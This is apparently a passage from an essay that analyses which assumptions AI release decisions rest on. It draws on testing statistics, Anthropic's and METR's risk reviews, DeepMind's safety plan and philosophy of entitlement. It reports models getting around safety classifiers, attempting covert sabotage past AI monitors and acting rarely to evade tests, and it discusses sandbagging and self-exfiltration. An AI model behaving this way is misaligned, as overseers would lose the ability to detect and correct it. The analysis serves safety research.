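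### Nobody agrees on what to measure

Some questions are hard to test because people do not agree on what result would answer them. The clearest case is whether an AI system could be conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system. This question is part of Worley's example, which asks whether an advanced AI would have a mind.

Scientists usually check a new measuring method against cases where they already know the answer. For consciousness, humans are the only cases everyone accepts, though many animals are almost as widely accepted. A measure that works on people might be detecting something that conscious beings and AI systems share, or something that only living brains have, and tests on people cannot show which.

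Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues have proposed the most developed method. They take the leading scientific theories of consciousness, derive a list of "indicator properties" from each, and check whether an AI system has them. Their 2023 report listed 14, and they defended the approach again in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025). The more indicators a system has, the more confident a person should be that it is conscious, though the indicators don't prove it. The method takes computational functionalism as a working assumption. This is the view that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever does the computing.

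The neuroscientist Anil Seth rejects that assumption. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he argues that consciousness probably depends on being a living organism. If he is right, a computer could have every indicator on the list and experience nothing. Examining the computer would not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what the findings would mean.

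The theories behind the indicators are unsettled. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a large collaboration, published a test of two of them, global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory, on 256 people. Supporters of both theories had agreed beforehand on what each predicted. The results fitted some of the predictions but challenged central claims of both theories.

Asking an AI system whether it has experiences does not settle the question. Language models learn from a great deal of human writing about feelings, so they would probably talk convincingly about experience whether or not they had any. Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call this the gaming problem. When Anthropic interviewed Mythos Preview about its own circumstances, the model said in 83% of the interviews that its reports might be unreliable because they came from its training. According to Anthropic's *System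 Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, that model repeatedly asked the company to check its reports against evidence from its internal states. But Anthropic does not think its internal evidence can settle the question either. Its probes for emotion concepts respond to the emotions of any character in a text, including the user, and Anthropic does not take their readings as evidence about subjective experience "in either direction".

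The philosopher Tom McClelland argues in *Agnosticism about artificial consciousness* (2025) that what we know about consciousness comes from living creatures and that nobody has good grounds for extending it to machines, so confident believers and confident sceptics about machine consciousness both go beyond the evidence. McClelland does not rule out that this could change. In *AI and Consciousness* (2025), Eric Schwitzgebel expects that people will soon build systems that are conscious according to some mainstream theories but not others, without being in a position to know which theories are right. Butlin and Long's group is more hopeful that evidence can at least make consciousness in a given system more or less probable. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that it was deeply uncertain whether Claude has morally relevant experiences or interests, and that it expected the uncertainty to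 persist.

People therefore also disagree about whether this obstacle is absolute. If consciousness is a matter of computation, better theories of human consciousness might eventually provide a way to measure it, and the obstacle is one of degree. If Seth is right, a better understanding of living things might also answer the question, by showing what computers lack. But both routes require people to agree on a theory first, and nothing suggests they will before the next few decisions about AI. The transfer assumption does not have this problem in the same form. People might argue about borderline failures, but hardly anyone would dispute that a released system had failed if it caused an irreversible disaster.

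### Rare failures need too many trials

Even when everyone agrees on what counts as a failure, a failure that happens rarely may not turn up in testing. Suppose that a system fails with the same probability p on every trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance equal to 5%:

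(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. J. A. Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought it to doctors' attention in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983), because surgeons tended to treat a short run of operations without complications as proof of safety. The rule gives an upper bound on p with 95% confidence, which means that if p were above the bound, a record this clean would turn up less than 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% chance that p is below the bound.

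| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 33 |
| 4,100 | about 1 in 1,370 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A bound of one in a million therefore takes about three million trials with no failures. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million trials.

When each trial is expensive, these numbers can be prohibitive. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated them for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report. In the United States, about 1.09 people died in road crashes for every 100 million miles people drove. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car was at least that safe, a company would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. With 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, this would take about twelve and a half years.

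AI developers can run trials much faster, but their most careful tests still fall well short of millions of trials. Anthropic ran about 4,100 audit investigations on Mythos 5.1, each usually containing many conversations. If some kind of misconduct never appeared in any of them, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its rate at about 1 in 1,370 investigations. Yet the company found some much rarer misconduct when it monitored real use by its own staff. The model worked around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 1 in 10,000 completions (single responses). By the same arithmetic, to have a 95% chance of seeing even one event that happens once in 10,000 trials, you would need about 30,000 trials.

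A very low failure rate may still be too high for a widely used system. At one failure in a million conversations, a billion conversations would contain about a thousand failures. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in 1993, writing about safety-critical software, that someone who starts with no other information and sees a program run for some time without failing should give only about even odds that it will run that long again without failing. A system usually does far more work after release than in testing, so a clean test record alone is weak evidence that the system will never fail in use. Other evidence, such as an understanding of how the system works, can improve those odds a great deal.

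A system that aimed to escape detection could exploit the difference in scale by misbehaving so rarely that testers would probably miss it. Anthropic tested whether its models could do this by telling them to take a harmless action, such as using a particular variable name, 1% of the time. Mythos 5.1 could act rarely when the prompt included a random string or a procedure for making one. When it had to find its own source of randomness, it never took the action in 4,000 samples. So the models currently seem unable to use this strategy without help. Anthropic noted that a model that acted even more rarely than it intended would be harder to catch with a test of fixed size.

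The difficulty of running enough trials varies. Running a program three million times is far more practical than driving 275 million miles. Testers can also do better than sampling situations at random by concentrating on those most likely to produce a failure. But the rule of three also assumes that trials are independent and take place under the same conditions as use, which is harder to achieve. Anthropic's 4,100 investigations came from about 2,100 starting instructions, so some were similar to others and added less information than independent trials would have. And if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, three million tests without a failure limit only the estimate of its failure rate in tests. For irreversible situations, a developer cannot run even one trial under the conditions of use without taking the risk that the trial was supposed to measure.

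### The decisive case cannot be repeated

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, has argued for years that humanity will get only one real try at controlling a machine much more intelligent than people. He restated the argument in May 2026 in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), drawing on three historical cases.

NASA's Viking 1 lander worked on the surface of Mars for six years. Nobody could go there to repair it, so its engineers built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to make its battery last longer. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could no longer receive anything, including a correction. Yudkowsky concludes that the ability to fix mistakes remotely reduces the danger of being out of reach but does not remove it,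 because a mistake can also break the system used to fix them.

NASA launched Mars Observer in 1992 at a cost of $813 million and lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes over eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience with earlier probes, had test chambers on the ground, and knew the physics almost exactly, but nobody had reproduced those eleven months on Earth.

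France began building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its borders, in 1929. Its generals had learned from the First World War. They expected an army to need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through the forested Ardennes, leaving time to send troops there. In 1940 the Germans came through too fast for the French to respond. France could not extend the forts and fight the campaign again.

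Yudkowsky uses the French case to answer people who say that AI developers get many tries because they build many systems. French soldiers fought German soldiers many times, and France could lose one of those fights without losing the war. But France had only one war to win or lose. Similarly, a shoe company can go bankrupt only once, however many times it redesigns its shoes.

The argument about AI is that some systems may eventually be capable of killing everyone if they tried, and a method for making such systems safe has to work at that point. But developers can only work out the method through experiments that people survive, which means experiments on systems that lack this capability and would know they lacked it if they reasoned correctly. In Yudkowsky's words, "there just isn't a nonlethal way to test out lethal levels of superintelligence." He compares this to lending someone ten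 dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion, since the same person may behave differently when the amount is worth stealing.

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers some ways around the problem. Researchers might trick a weaker AI into believing that it could seize power, and watch what it does. But an AI that falls for the trick differs from one capable enough to find a real opportunity and understand it in detail. Researchers might instead read an AI's internal states to predict what it would do with a real opportunity. This would depend on a theory of how AI minds work and how they change as they become more capable, and nobody could have tested that theory on an AI that was really able to seize power.

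Several researchers had answered earlier versions of the argument. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, accused Yudkowsky of conflating the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano expected researchers to learn a lot from trial and error. Sam Marks, commenting on Christiano's essay, added that AI systems may start trying to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers a chance to study the problem. In an essay on "first critical tries" (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observed that people can still learn from failures that do not end in catastrophe, and might catch systems attempting to take over. He also asked whether a first critical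 try has to happen, since people might avoid ever giving AI systems enough power to take over.

Yudkowsky replies in the new essay that he never denied that people learn from earlier systems. NASA learned from earlier probes, and Mars Observer would have failed sooner without those lessons. He questions whether people learn enough. One reader commented below the essay that this makes the disagreement quantitative. Both sides accept that there may be a first critical try and that people learn something from earlier experiments. They disagree about how much carries over, which the reader thinks the essay's arguments do not establish.

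The objection seems right, because people sometimes succeed at the first try. Viking 1 was NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, and it succeeded. Germany also had only one try at getting through the Ardennes in 1940, and got through. A single try is dangerous mainly when people understand the situation badly. Yudkowsky also claims that developers understand AI systems far less well than NASA understood spacecraft. His argument depends mostly on that claim, which the historical cases do not establish.

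Recent tests give Marks's hope some support. Anthropic instructed Mythos 5.1 to carry out a harmful side task during ordinary work without making a monitor, another AI model checking its work, suspicious. In one set of tests, it succeeded in 16–17% of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning and in about 25% when the monitor could not. So the model usually failed to do the harm undetected, although it was following instructions rather than choosing to deceive. In a second set, which was closer to real use, it succeeded more often than any model Anthropic had previously released. The period in which developers can easily catch deception may therefore be shrinking. Developers have also learned from failures that were not critical. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

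Nobody can fully rehearse a situation if failing the rehearsal would itself be the disaster. People can learn something from lower-stakes situations, and the transfer assumption is about how much. Developers can get some evidence by predicting how each more capable model will behave and then checking, but a long run of correct predictions would not guarantee the next one. *A Closer Look at Before and After* gives the example of Newtonian mechanics, which made superb predictions for two centuries but would fail for a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light. The main warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had measured that discrepancy by 1859, more than half a century before Einstein explained it, but they could not have known from the measurement alone how much of Newton's theory would have to be replaced.

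## Which assumptions do current AI decisions rest on, and which of them are forced?

Developers and outside reviewers have written down many of the assumptions behind recent decisions about AI. Nearly all of these assumptions are uncertain, but a decision-maker can often avoid relying on them. An assumption is forced when all of the following hold:

- The choice depends on it. One option is best if the assumption is true, and a different option is best if it is false.
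- No evidence that anyone can obtain before the deadline would settle it.
- The decision-maker has no fallback, meaning an option that does acceptably well whether the assumption is true or false.

An assumption is settled once the evidence is good enough to show which option to take, even if the assumption hasn't been proved. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "felicitous falsehoods" for simplifications that are not strictly true but are true enough for the decision. For example, treating the ground as flat is accurate enough for laying out a house but not for mapping a continent.

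In the release decision, whether the transfer assumption is forced depends on whether the developer has a fallback. A fallback is any option whose worst payoff is at least c, the lowest payoff the developer could accept. Releasing has a worst payoff of −10,000 and holding back has a worst payoff of 0, so holding back is a fallback for a developer that can accept 0. For that developer the transfer assumption is not forced, even though the choice depends on it and tests cannot settle it. If c is 20, perhaps because the company would go bankrupt without some return, neither option is a fallback and the assumption is forced.

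People can disagree about c. Bankruptcy may be unacceptable to a company's investors, while everyone else would much prefer it to even a small risk of catastrophe. So an assumption can be forced for a company without being forced for the society that would suffer if the company were wrong. Holding back might also be worth less than 0 if a less careful rival would then go first.

### Untested and untestable

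In 1954 the United States set off a thermonuclear bomb called Castle Bravo on Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected it to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. More than a thousand people suffered serious exposure to radiation, and the number who died is still disputed.

*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) explains that the bomb's designers wrongly assumed only one of the two forms of lithium in its fuel, lithium-6, would contribute to the yield. In the explosion, the other form, lithium-7, also turned into tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and the extra tritium nearly tripled the yield.

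Physicists could have discovered this without exploding a bomb, by firing fast neutrons at lithium-7 in a laboratory and looking for tritium. According to Richard Rhodes's history *Dark Sun* (1995), scientists at Los Alamos had measured how lithium reacts, but with a technique that missed this reaction. The mistake concerned most of the fuel, since about 60% of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-7.

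The planners could therefore have tested their assumption about lithium-7 but didn't, and it was never forced. They also had a fallback, since they could have moved people out of a much larger area before the detonation. But they had no reason to consider either option, because they thought they already knew what lithium-7 would do. This seriously limits any test for forced assumptions, because people can apply it only to assumptions they have noticed.

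Nielsen contrasts Castle Bravo with an earlier question. In 1946 physicists investigated whether a thermonuclear explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end almost all life on Earth. They could not safely test this, but they calculated correctly that it would not happen. So people can sometimes settle a question without testing it if they understand the underlying process well enough. But the designers of Castle Bravo also relied on calculation, and Nielsen is glad their mistake was about lithium and not nitrogen.

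Another untested assumption failed in 2026. Testers had assumed that some AI agents were isolated, but *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the agents had access to the internet.

### Can the models hide what they are doing?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, explains why the company judged the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models to be low as of 15 July. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model, known only as "Model 2", that Anthropic uses internally. The report's assumptions are unusually easy to find because Anthropic breaks its argument into eight numbered claims and lists ways it could be wrong.

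Anthropic distinguishes between misalignment that it already knows about and misalignment that it does not. It divides the unknown kind into pervasive misalignment, which affects behaviour across a broad range of inputs, and context-dependent misalignment, which appears in conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. For each kind, it reasons that

expected harm = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × fraction of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

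Anthropic then argues that enough of these factors are small. Much of the argument depends on its first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. These are abilities to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and control them. As thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic admits that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

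To take an example with invented numbers, suppose Anthropic thinks there is a 1% chance that some dangerous kind of misalignment exists, and that safeguards would fail to prevent 10% of the harm. The expected harm is then 0.1% of the full harm. But if the models are good at hiding misalignment, the absence of visible misbehaviour is weak evidence for either number. The chance might be 10% and the unprevented fraction 90%, which gives 9%, or ninety times as much. The formula is still correct, but the mistaken assumption that the models aren't good at hiding would have made both factors too small.

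The same problem affects Anthropic's argument about monitoring. For harms that people could reverse, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably need many attempts and that monitors would probably catch at least one. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of detection, the chance of catching at least one of 50 would be

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

A model that knew where the gaps in monitoring were could make all 50 attempts there, and the chance of catching it would be close to zero. Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of these gaps. And if a single attempt could do irreversible harm, the monitors would have only a 5% chance of catching it, however well they did over 50 attempts. Anthropic treats irreversible threats separately, focusing on a model copying itself out of the company or running unnoticed on its own computers, and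 argues that safeguards would probably limit the damage. thezvi rejects that argument for a model that has already escaped, and this does seem the weakest part of Anthropic's case, because the company would have little control over such a model.

Some of these assumptions can be tested by ordinary measurement. Anthropic tested a two-stage monitoring system in which a second filter removed false alarms before people reviewed the rest. The filter reduced false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the genuine problems. Anyone who assumes that such a filter keeps the genuine problems can check by planting some and counting how many reach the reviewers.

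Covert capabilities are harder to measure. Anthropic's evidence is that its models do badly when testers ask them to reason without showing it, leave things out of their written reasoning, disguise their actions or misbehave only at selected moments. But a model good at concealment might do badly on purpose. Researchers can reduce this worry, but not remove it, by training a model to succeed at concealment and measuring how well it does. thezvi doubts some of the evidence but thinks the claim is probably true for now, and expects it to become less true over time.

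Anthropic's decision about how to use Model 2 depends on this assumption, because a model that could defeat oversight would need much tighter restrictions. But the assumption was probably not forced in July 2026, because Anthropic could have kept using Model 2 as it did at first, in a limited way and in parts of the company with better controls. The company would have given up some useful work, but it would have relied much less on the model being unable to hide.

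### How long will capabilities stay limited?

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment was low, but for a different reason. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes based this best guess mainly on the models' limited capabilities and put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

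Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but asked for no redactions and did not change the review's conclusions. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers' reason is easier to test than Anthropic's. To find out whether a model can carry out a long attack or run a research project unaided, testers can give it the task and see how far it gets, without knowing its goals. They still have to assume that it isn't hiding abilities by failing on purpose. But limited capability could make a catastrophe unlikely even if the model's goals were bad.

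The drawback is that the assumption can't be relied on indefinitely, because each more capable model makes it less likely to be true. For example, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. That threshold is crossed when automating AI research doubles the pace of AI progress, compared with the pace before AI began to speed it up.

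A developer can therefore reasonably rely on limited capability today and still face a forced assumption later. Once its models are capable enough to cause a catastrophe, it will need to rely on their alignment or on its safeguards, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not find the evidence for either convincing enough. The developer has until then to improve the evidence or find a fallback, but it may not know how long that is. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its report that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

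### The five assumptions in Google DeepMind's plan

The possibility of sudden change also matters to Google DeepMind. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published in April 2025 by Rohin Shah and colleagues at the company, states five background assumptions of their safety plan. Most are not forced, for different reasons.

| Assumption | Consequence if it is false | Forced? |
|---|---|---|
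| Developers will keep using broadly today's methods for now | Some safety techniques will need replacing | No. Developers would probably notice a change of method and could adapt |
| AI progress will not stop at human level | Developers will have prepared for systems that never arrive | No. Preparing does acceptably well either way |
| Nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive | A plan made for a particular date would have been enough | No. Developers can prepare measures that they could use at short notice |
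| AI may speed up its own development | Developers will have more time than they planned for | No. Planning for less time does acceptably well either way |
| Capabilities will not jump far ahead of the computing power and research that go into them | Safeguards that worked on one model may fail on the next | Possibly |

A plan can avoid assuming when very capable AI will arrive. Nobody can settle the date, though it matters a great deal for what to work on. The DeepMind researchers prefer measures that a company could put in place quickly whenever it needed them, so they do not have to assume a date. The drawback is that this favours safety methods that work with today's technology over slower research that might eventually work better.

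The last assumption, which they call approximate continuity, is more troublesome. They accept that AI may advance very fast in calendar time, but they assume that gradual increases in computing power and research effort will not produce large, sudden jumps in general capability. If they are right, they can test a safety method on existing systems, find out where it fails, and correct it before systems become much more capable. If there are large jumps, a developer could go in a single step from a model it can control to one it cannot.

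Past progress gives some support for expecting general capability to grow without sudden jumps, but less for expecting the same of the particular behaviours that matter for safety. In a possibility thezvi describes, a model that understands the risks of being caught would attempt a dangerous strategy only when it expected to succeed, which might be long after it first became able to try. Its tested abilities could then grow smoothly while its behaviour changed abruptly.

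A developer training its next model cannot fully check the continuity assumption beforehand, though it can train in smaller steps and examine each one. Smaller steps help if behaviour changes smoothly with capability, but they help less if it changes abruptly at some point. The remaining option is to stop at a level of capability that people already know how to control. A developer is forced to assume continuity only if it has ruled out stopping, and ruling it out is the developer's own choice.

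### Would a limit on perplexity limit the danger?

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may surpass people, and stop at each limit until they have shown that their safeguards are adequate. *The Next Web* reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as the measure.

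Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, which are words or pieces of words, let pᵢ be the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came at position i. Then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gives each correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight options. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Because better models have lower perplexity, a limit would set a minimum perplexity, and models could go below it only with stronger safeguards.

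The proposal assumes that perplexity tracks the abilities that make a model dangerous. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic disputed this on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it. Kaplan also thought that a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for results. A model can get much better at finishing long tasks this way without getting better at predicting text, so two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in what they can do.

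This dispute is mostly about something people can check and, like the behaviour of lithium-7, it should be checked before anyone relies on it. Companies can measure the perplexity of their existing models, test what those models can do, and see how closely the two are correlated. If the correlation is weak, they can add other measures to the agreement.

Measurements on existing models would not fully settle whether perplexity is a reliable measure of ability under a limit. Companies now have a strong reason to lower perplexity, but a limit would give them a reason to keep it high while making their models more capable in other ways. Perplexity might then stop tracking ability, and nobody could observe that until the limit took effect. But OpenAI proposed limits that would change over time, so companies could correct a bad measure if they noticed the problem before it let a dangerous model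 through.

Even with a perfect measure, a company would still have to make the transfer assumption. It would have to use models still within the limit to show that its safeguards were adequate, and then rely on those safeguards for models beyond the limit.

### Is "fundamental" an excuse to stop looking?

Worley later developed the ideas behind the 2019 paper into a book, *Fundamental Uncertainty*, which argues that epistemic circularity leaves all knowledge of the truth uncertain. A 2026 essay on the book objected that calling an uncertainty fundamental gives people "an excuse to stop looking".

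The essay turns Worley's argument on itself. If people might be wrong about their most basic standards for judging truth, they might also be wrong about which questions nobody can answer. They can never be sure that an uncertainty is fundamental, so they cannot use that label to justify giving up. The essay also argues that many disputes that seem impossible to resolve turn into ordinary questions when people care about the answer. Someone with coeliac disease doesn't need to decide whether a herbal drink is really "tea", because they can ask whether it contains gluten. People who disagree about whether someone who finds a lost wallet should keep a fee can ask whether they would rather live in a town where finders do or one where they don't.

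The wallet example is less convincing than the tea example. Comparing the two towns shows what happens in each, but two people could agree about all of that and still prefer different towns. In *Review of Fundamental Uncertainty*, the pseudonymous writer TAG argues that uncertainty is spread very unevenly. People can often check whether a prediction came true, but it is harder to establish what caused the result, and they cannot learn what is good from observation alone. On that view, the essay is right that a blanket appeal to fundamental uncertainty is suspect, but wrong that ordinary evidence can settle everything.

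The objection is strong against a developer that uses the label "forced" to avoid a test it could run, such as a test of its misuse classifiers or its monitoring. It is weaker against the label itself, because calling an assumption forced is a judgement about one decision and one deadline. A developer can say that no evidence will arrive by March without claiming that none ever will, and it can keep looking for evidence after it decides.

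In a reply to the essay, Worley accepted much of the criticism, writing that fundamental uncertainty "is rarely load bearing on any decisions" and agreeing that it becomes dangerous if it stops people thinking. Worley added that people drawn to the idea of understanding everything still need to know about this uncertainty, so that they do not imagine certainty where there is none.

This is a significant concession from someone who argued in 2019 that alignment research must take a position on whether moral facts exist. An uncertainty that is not load-bearing does not change which option is best, so it cannot produce a forced assumption. The existence of moral facts does seem to be that kind of uncertainty for most decisions about releasing a model. People can agree that an irreversible disaster would be terrible whether or not they believe in moral facts, and neither view would be their reason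 for releasing a system. The question would matter more to someone permanently fixing how an AI system should resolve conflicts between people's values. Even they would have a fallback if they could leave the method open to correction.

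## Can it be reasonable to accept an assumption without evidence for it?

A developer facing a forced assumption cannot wait for evidence and has no fallback, so it has to act on the assumption without having established it. In his theory of entitlement, or warrant without evidence, Wright tries to specify in detail when doing so is rational. He designed the theory to answer sceptics about the material world, but his conditions are precise enough to apply to the transfer assumption.

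### Rational trust

Suppose you count the books on a shelf and get 26. Your answer is only as reliable as your eyesight, memory and counting, none of which you checked. You could have your eyes tested, but you would have to read the optician's report with the same eyes. As Wittgenstein argued, checking always leaves something unchecked. Wright concludes from this, in Wright and Davies, that responsible inquiry cannot require people to check everything first.

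Wright concedes, at least for the sake of argument, that nobody can rationally believe something without evidence. An entitlement is therefore a warrant to accept a proposition, which means treating it as true when reasoning or acting, whether or not one believes it. For example, people in a courtroom must assume the defendant is innocent until the prosecution proves guilt, whatever they privately think.

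But Wright needs something stronger than acting on an assumption. If you look out of the window and see snow, you cannot rationally believe that it is snowing while keeping an open mind about whether your eyes work. You could only work out what you would believe if they worked. So he appeals to trust, which excludes doubt as belief does but can be rational with little or no evidence.

### Could the transfer assumption be an entitlement?

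Wright's main kind of entitlement belongs to a cognitive project, such as finding out how many books are on a shelf by counting them. A person is entitled to trust a proposition when all of these conditions hold:

- The project presupposes the proposition, so anyone who doubted it would have to doubt the project's competence or significance.
- There is no sufficient reason to believe that the proposition is untrue.
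- Any attempt to justify the proposition would rely on further presuppositions that are no more secure, and so on without end.
- The project is indispensable or valuable enough. In particular, its failure would be no worse than not attempting it, and its success would be better.

Trust in one's own eyesight usually meets all of these conditions. Wright illustrates what they exclude by imagining someone who predicts the winners at Newmarket racecourse by rolling a pair of dice for each horse. This method presupposes that dice can predict races. There is every reason to doubt that, and anyone could discredit the method by comparing its predictions with the results, which would rest on much safer presuppositions than the method itself does.

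The transfer assumption clearly meets the condition about presupposition, since a developer that doubts it cannot use good test results as a reason for release. The condition about contrary reasons is harder to judge. Anthropic found that an early version of Mythos Preview behaved moderately worse when the company dampened its awareness of being tested. That is a specific reason to doubt that good behaviour in tests carries over, but it may not be enough reason to believe that it won't for a new system. A developer might therefore claim that the assumption technically meets the condition. But Wright also suggests that the warrant for a claim is no stronger than the warrant for any of its presuppositions that people have a specific reason to doubt.

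The condition about endless checking doesn't fit well either. Some checks on the transfer assumption have safer presuppositions, such as predicting how the next model will behave in ordinary use and then seeing whether the prediction holds. Only the release itself would settle the matter, and it would need no further check after it, but it could be disastrous.

The assumption most clearly fails the criterion of value. If the tests mislead the developer into releasing an untrustworthy system, the outcome is far worse than if the developer had never run them. The developer could avoid this by running the tests without acting on the results, but then it would not need to trust the tests.

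So the transfer assumption is not an entitlement of this kind. It might still be true, but the developer needs evidence before relying on it. Jenkins (2007) points out in *Entitlement and rationality* that although nobody can check everything, a scientist who trusted complex and sensitive instruments for years without ever checking them would be acting irresponsibly.

### Reichenbach's argument that there is nothing to lose

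Wright also describes strategic entitlement, which does not depend on a regress of checks. He based it on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's argument about induction, the practice of inferring from observed cases to unobserved ones. David Hume had pointed out that induction's past success is no independent reason to expect it to keep working, because inferring future success from past success is itself induction. Reichenbach accepted this, but thought people could justify using induction without first showing that it would succeed. He compared this to operating on a patient when the doctor does not know whether the operation will help, but does know that nothing else will.

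Wright sets the argument out as a table:

| | Nature is uniform | Nature is haphazard |
|---|---|---|
| Use induction | Many true and useful beliefs | Few true and useful beliefs |
| Use another method | Few true and useful beliefs | Few true and useful beliefs |

One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every column and better in at least one. Using induction dominates here, so a person can choose it without knowing how likely nature is to be uniform. Induction works if any method does, and if none does, using it loses nothing. The bottom-right cell is the most doubtful, because some other method, such as consulting a clairvoyant, might work even if induction fails. Reichenbach replied that if the clairvoyant kept succeeding, people could discover this by induction from the clairvoyant's record.

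Wright illustrates the reasoning with Robinson Crusoe, starving on an island where the only food is strange fruit. Eating the fruit will save him if it is nutritious, and if it isn't, he will die whether he eats it or not. Eating is therefore the dominant strategy, although he has no evidence that the fruit is safe. In general, a person is strategically entitled to accept a proposition if they have no sufficient reason to believe it is untrue and acting as though they had a justified belief in it is a dominant strategy. The entitlement may apply in only one context, as Crusoe's does, or in every context, as Wright thinks it might for the uniformity of nature.

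At first Wright thought this argument could justify acting on an assumption but not trusting it. Suppose you need to measure a table and your only tape measure may be inaccurate. You have nothing to lose by using it, but you can't conclude that the table is as long as the tape indicates. Wright later decided he could solve the problem by making trust one of the options, so that the top row of the decision table becomes "trust that induction works". People cannot simply decide to trust something, but he thinks the decision table can still show that the trust they already have is rational.

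The argument does not work for the transfer assumption. In the release table, relying on the assumption yields 100 rather than 40 if it is true, but −10,000 rather than 0 if it is false. Crusoe has nothing to lose by eating the strange fruit because he will starve otherwise. If he had enough coconuts to stay alive, though thin and miserable, eating the fruit would no longer dominate, because it could kill him. Likewise, a developer that can hold its system back could end up worse off by releasing it.

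The developer might reply that it is only trying to predict how the system will behave, and that if tests can't predict this, nothing else will do better. This is the closest the developer can get to Reichenbach's argument. But other methods, such as studying the system's internal workings, might do better than tests. And no prediction can be better than a false one, because people act on predictions.

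### False beliefs count too

The philosopher Nikolaj Pedersen found a similar fault in Wright's argument for trusting the senses. Wright counts only the true beliefs a person gains, but people also want to avoid false ones. If the senses are unreliable, trusting them leads to many false beliefs that withholding trust would avoid, so trusting does not dominate withholding trust.

Pedersen later proposed a way to rescue the argument, and Moretti's *Problems for Wright's entitlement theory* sets out that proposal as a simple score. Suppose people also value having coherent beliefs and being able to see their beliefs as the results of a search for truth. They can achieve both even if their senses deceive them. In each column, a strategy scores a point for each goal it meets. The top two rows below count all four goals, and the bottom two count only gaining true beliefs and avoiding false ones.

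| | Senses reliable | Senses unreliable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the senses (four goals) | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Withhold trust (four goals) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Trust the senses (two goals) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Withhold trust (two goals) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With four goals, trust does better in both columns. Moretti objects that many philosophers value coherence only because it helps people find truth or avoid error. On that view, coherence has no value when the senses are unreliable, so the totals in that column are equal and trust no longer dominates.

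Moretti's objection is especially strong for a developer. If an AI system causes a disaster, it doesn't help that the developer's beliefs about it fit together well. The scores also count every error as one point, but in the release decision a single false belief can do far more harm than many true ones could do good.

### Practical and epistemic reasons

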